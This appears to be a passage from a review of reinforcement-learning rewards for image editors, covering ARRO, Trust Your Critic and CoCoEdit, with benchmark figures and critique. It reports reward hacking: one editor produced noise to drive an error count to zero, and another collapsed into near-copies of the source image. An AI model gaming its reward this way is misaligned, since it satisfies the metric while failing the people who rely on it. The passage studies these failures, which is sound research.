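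### What ARRO achieved

Chen and colleagues trained on about 10,000 requests and tested the result on four benchmarks. Their main measure was Luo and colleagues' EditScore, a judge that rates an edit from 0 to 10.

| Reward used in training | Average EditScore |
|---|---|
| None (the original FLUX.1 Kontext) | 5.21 |
| ARRO | 5.88 |
| ARRO without merging the lists | 4.96 |
| Both counts combined before standardising | 4.35 |
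| Unimplemented changes only | 4.09 |
| EditScore's ratings for instruction following and consistency | 3.78 |
| Unintended changes only | about 0 |

The editor in the last row, trained only to avoid unintended changes, exploited the reward in an unexpected way. After about 170 training steps, it produced noise rather than returning the source image, and the count of unintended changes fell towards zero. A pixel comparison would have caught this immediately.

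The rise from 5.21 to 5.88 is weak evidence of better preservation, because EditScore's rating for instruction following rose from 6.60 to 7.35 while its consistency rating stayed flat, at 8.36 before training and 8.31 after. A pixel comparison on 600 examples provides better evidence. It found a modest gain, with the average difference outside the target falling by 8.4%, but the editor trained on EditScore's ratings achieved a 6.8% reduction despite being much worse overall. Chen and colleagues drew the examples at random from benchmarks that include style changes and rotations, so some of the remaining difference may be legitimate.

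The figure of 3.78 shows that ARRO's rewards worked better than two of EditScore's ratings in ARRO's own set-up, but not that EditScore is a poor reward in general. When Luo and colleagues used EditScore to train the same base editor, the editor's score on GEdit-Bench rose from 6.15 to 6.87. They rewarded the overall score, which includes image quality, and averaged four readings of each output. The ARRO control left out image quality and used a different training algorithm.

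People's judgements support that narrower claim. Ten evaluators compared outputs for 60 examples and preferred ARRO 61% of the time and the EditScore-trained control 23%. Chen and colleagues also used the rewards to train another editor, OmniGen2, and evaluators preferred the trained version 54% of the time and the original 29%. Evaluators judged overall quality in both tests, so the results don't show which editor made fewer unrequested changes.

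The fault lists look fairly reliable. Two annotators checked 565 listed faults and agreed that 553 were visible in the pictures. They did not measure how often the model assigned a fault to the wrong candidate, which matters because each candidate's reward depends on its own count. In a separate test with 20 pictures of simple rendered objects, the largest pair of models tried counted the unintended changes correctly in 14. Counting small changes to a real face is presumably harder.

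### Rewards that teach copying

The near-copy's narrow win in the worked example has a counterpart in a real experiment. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Critic*, trained Qwen-Image-Edit with a reward model that rates execution (whether the editor made the requested change) and consistency with the source. With both ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, their first reward was

0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency

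When the reward is the average of the execution and consistency scores, a perfect copy of the original image earns 0.5, from 0 for execution and 1 for consistency. A clumsy edit that scores 0.5 for execution and 0.4 for consistency earns only 0.45. Preserving a picture is also much easier than editing it well, and training drove the editor towards near-copies. Its overall score on GEdit-Bench fell from 7.54 to 1.06, while its image-quality score rose from 7.86 to 8.71.

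Raising the weight on execution to 0.6 brought the overall score back only to 6.51. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the sum with a product:

execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency)

The copy now earns nothing, while the clumsy edit earns 0.38. With this reward the overall score rose to 7.84, higher than before training.

The new formula gives more weight to completing the edit than to preserving the rest of the picture. A complete edit that ruins everything else earns 0.6, while a half-finished edit that preserves everything else earns 0.5. The main results don't compare pixels outside the target, so they show that the formula stopped the copying but not that the editor makes fewer unrequested changes than it did originally. The reward model is also less accurate on consistency than on execution. On a five-point scale, its ratings differed from human ratings by an average of 0.73 points for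 consistency and 0.53 for execution.

### Faults that training may miss

Training that scores candidates only against one another does not penalise a change that all of them make. If all 16 candidates smooth the forehead, they all lose the same point, and subtracting the group's average cancels the penalty. ARRO's data filter also discards examples in which every candidate has the same number of unintended changes. A strong learned prior is likely to affect every candidate, so this kind of training may work least well on the most consistent unrequested changes. CoCoEdit's penalty avoids the problem outside the mask, because it compares each prediction directly with the source.

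Another gap is the content an editor invents when it extends a picture (outpainting). ARRO trained on six kinds of edit, such as adding, moving or recolouring an object, but not on outpainting. Its average EditScore on 50 outpainting requests still rose slightly, from 4.71 to 4.89, but EditScore measures general quality, so it doesn't show whether the clothes invented below a headshot became more or less revealing.

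None of the four reinforcement-learning papers (CoCoEdit, Edit-GRPO, ARRO and *Trust Your Critic*) reports sexualised or demographic change among its main results, although other training studies may have measured it. The 8.4% reduction is an average, so it could come entirely from backgrounds while faces lighten as much as before. Reward training could even make such changes worse. Optimising for PickScore made text-to-image pictures of women more sexual, and EditReward gave high scores to some edits with badly altered backgrounds. ARRO's outputs also scored higher on ImageReward, which isn't reassuring because optimising for ImageReward turned most non-White subjects White.

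ARRO's lists could make this easy to test. Researchers could give the original and trained editors the same matched portraits and unrelated instructions, then have the vision-language model list the unintended changes. They could count the entries about lighter skin, altered facial features or more revealing clothes separately for each group, and people could check a sample for changes the model missed.
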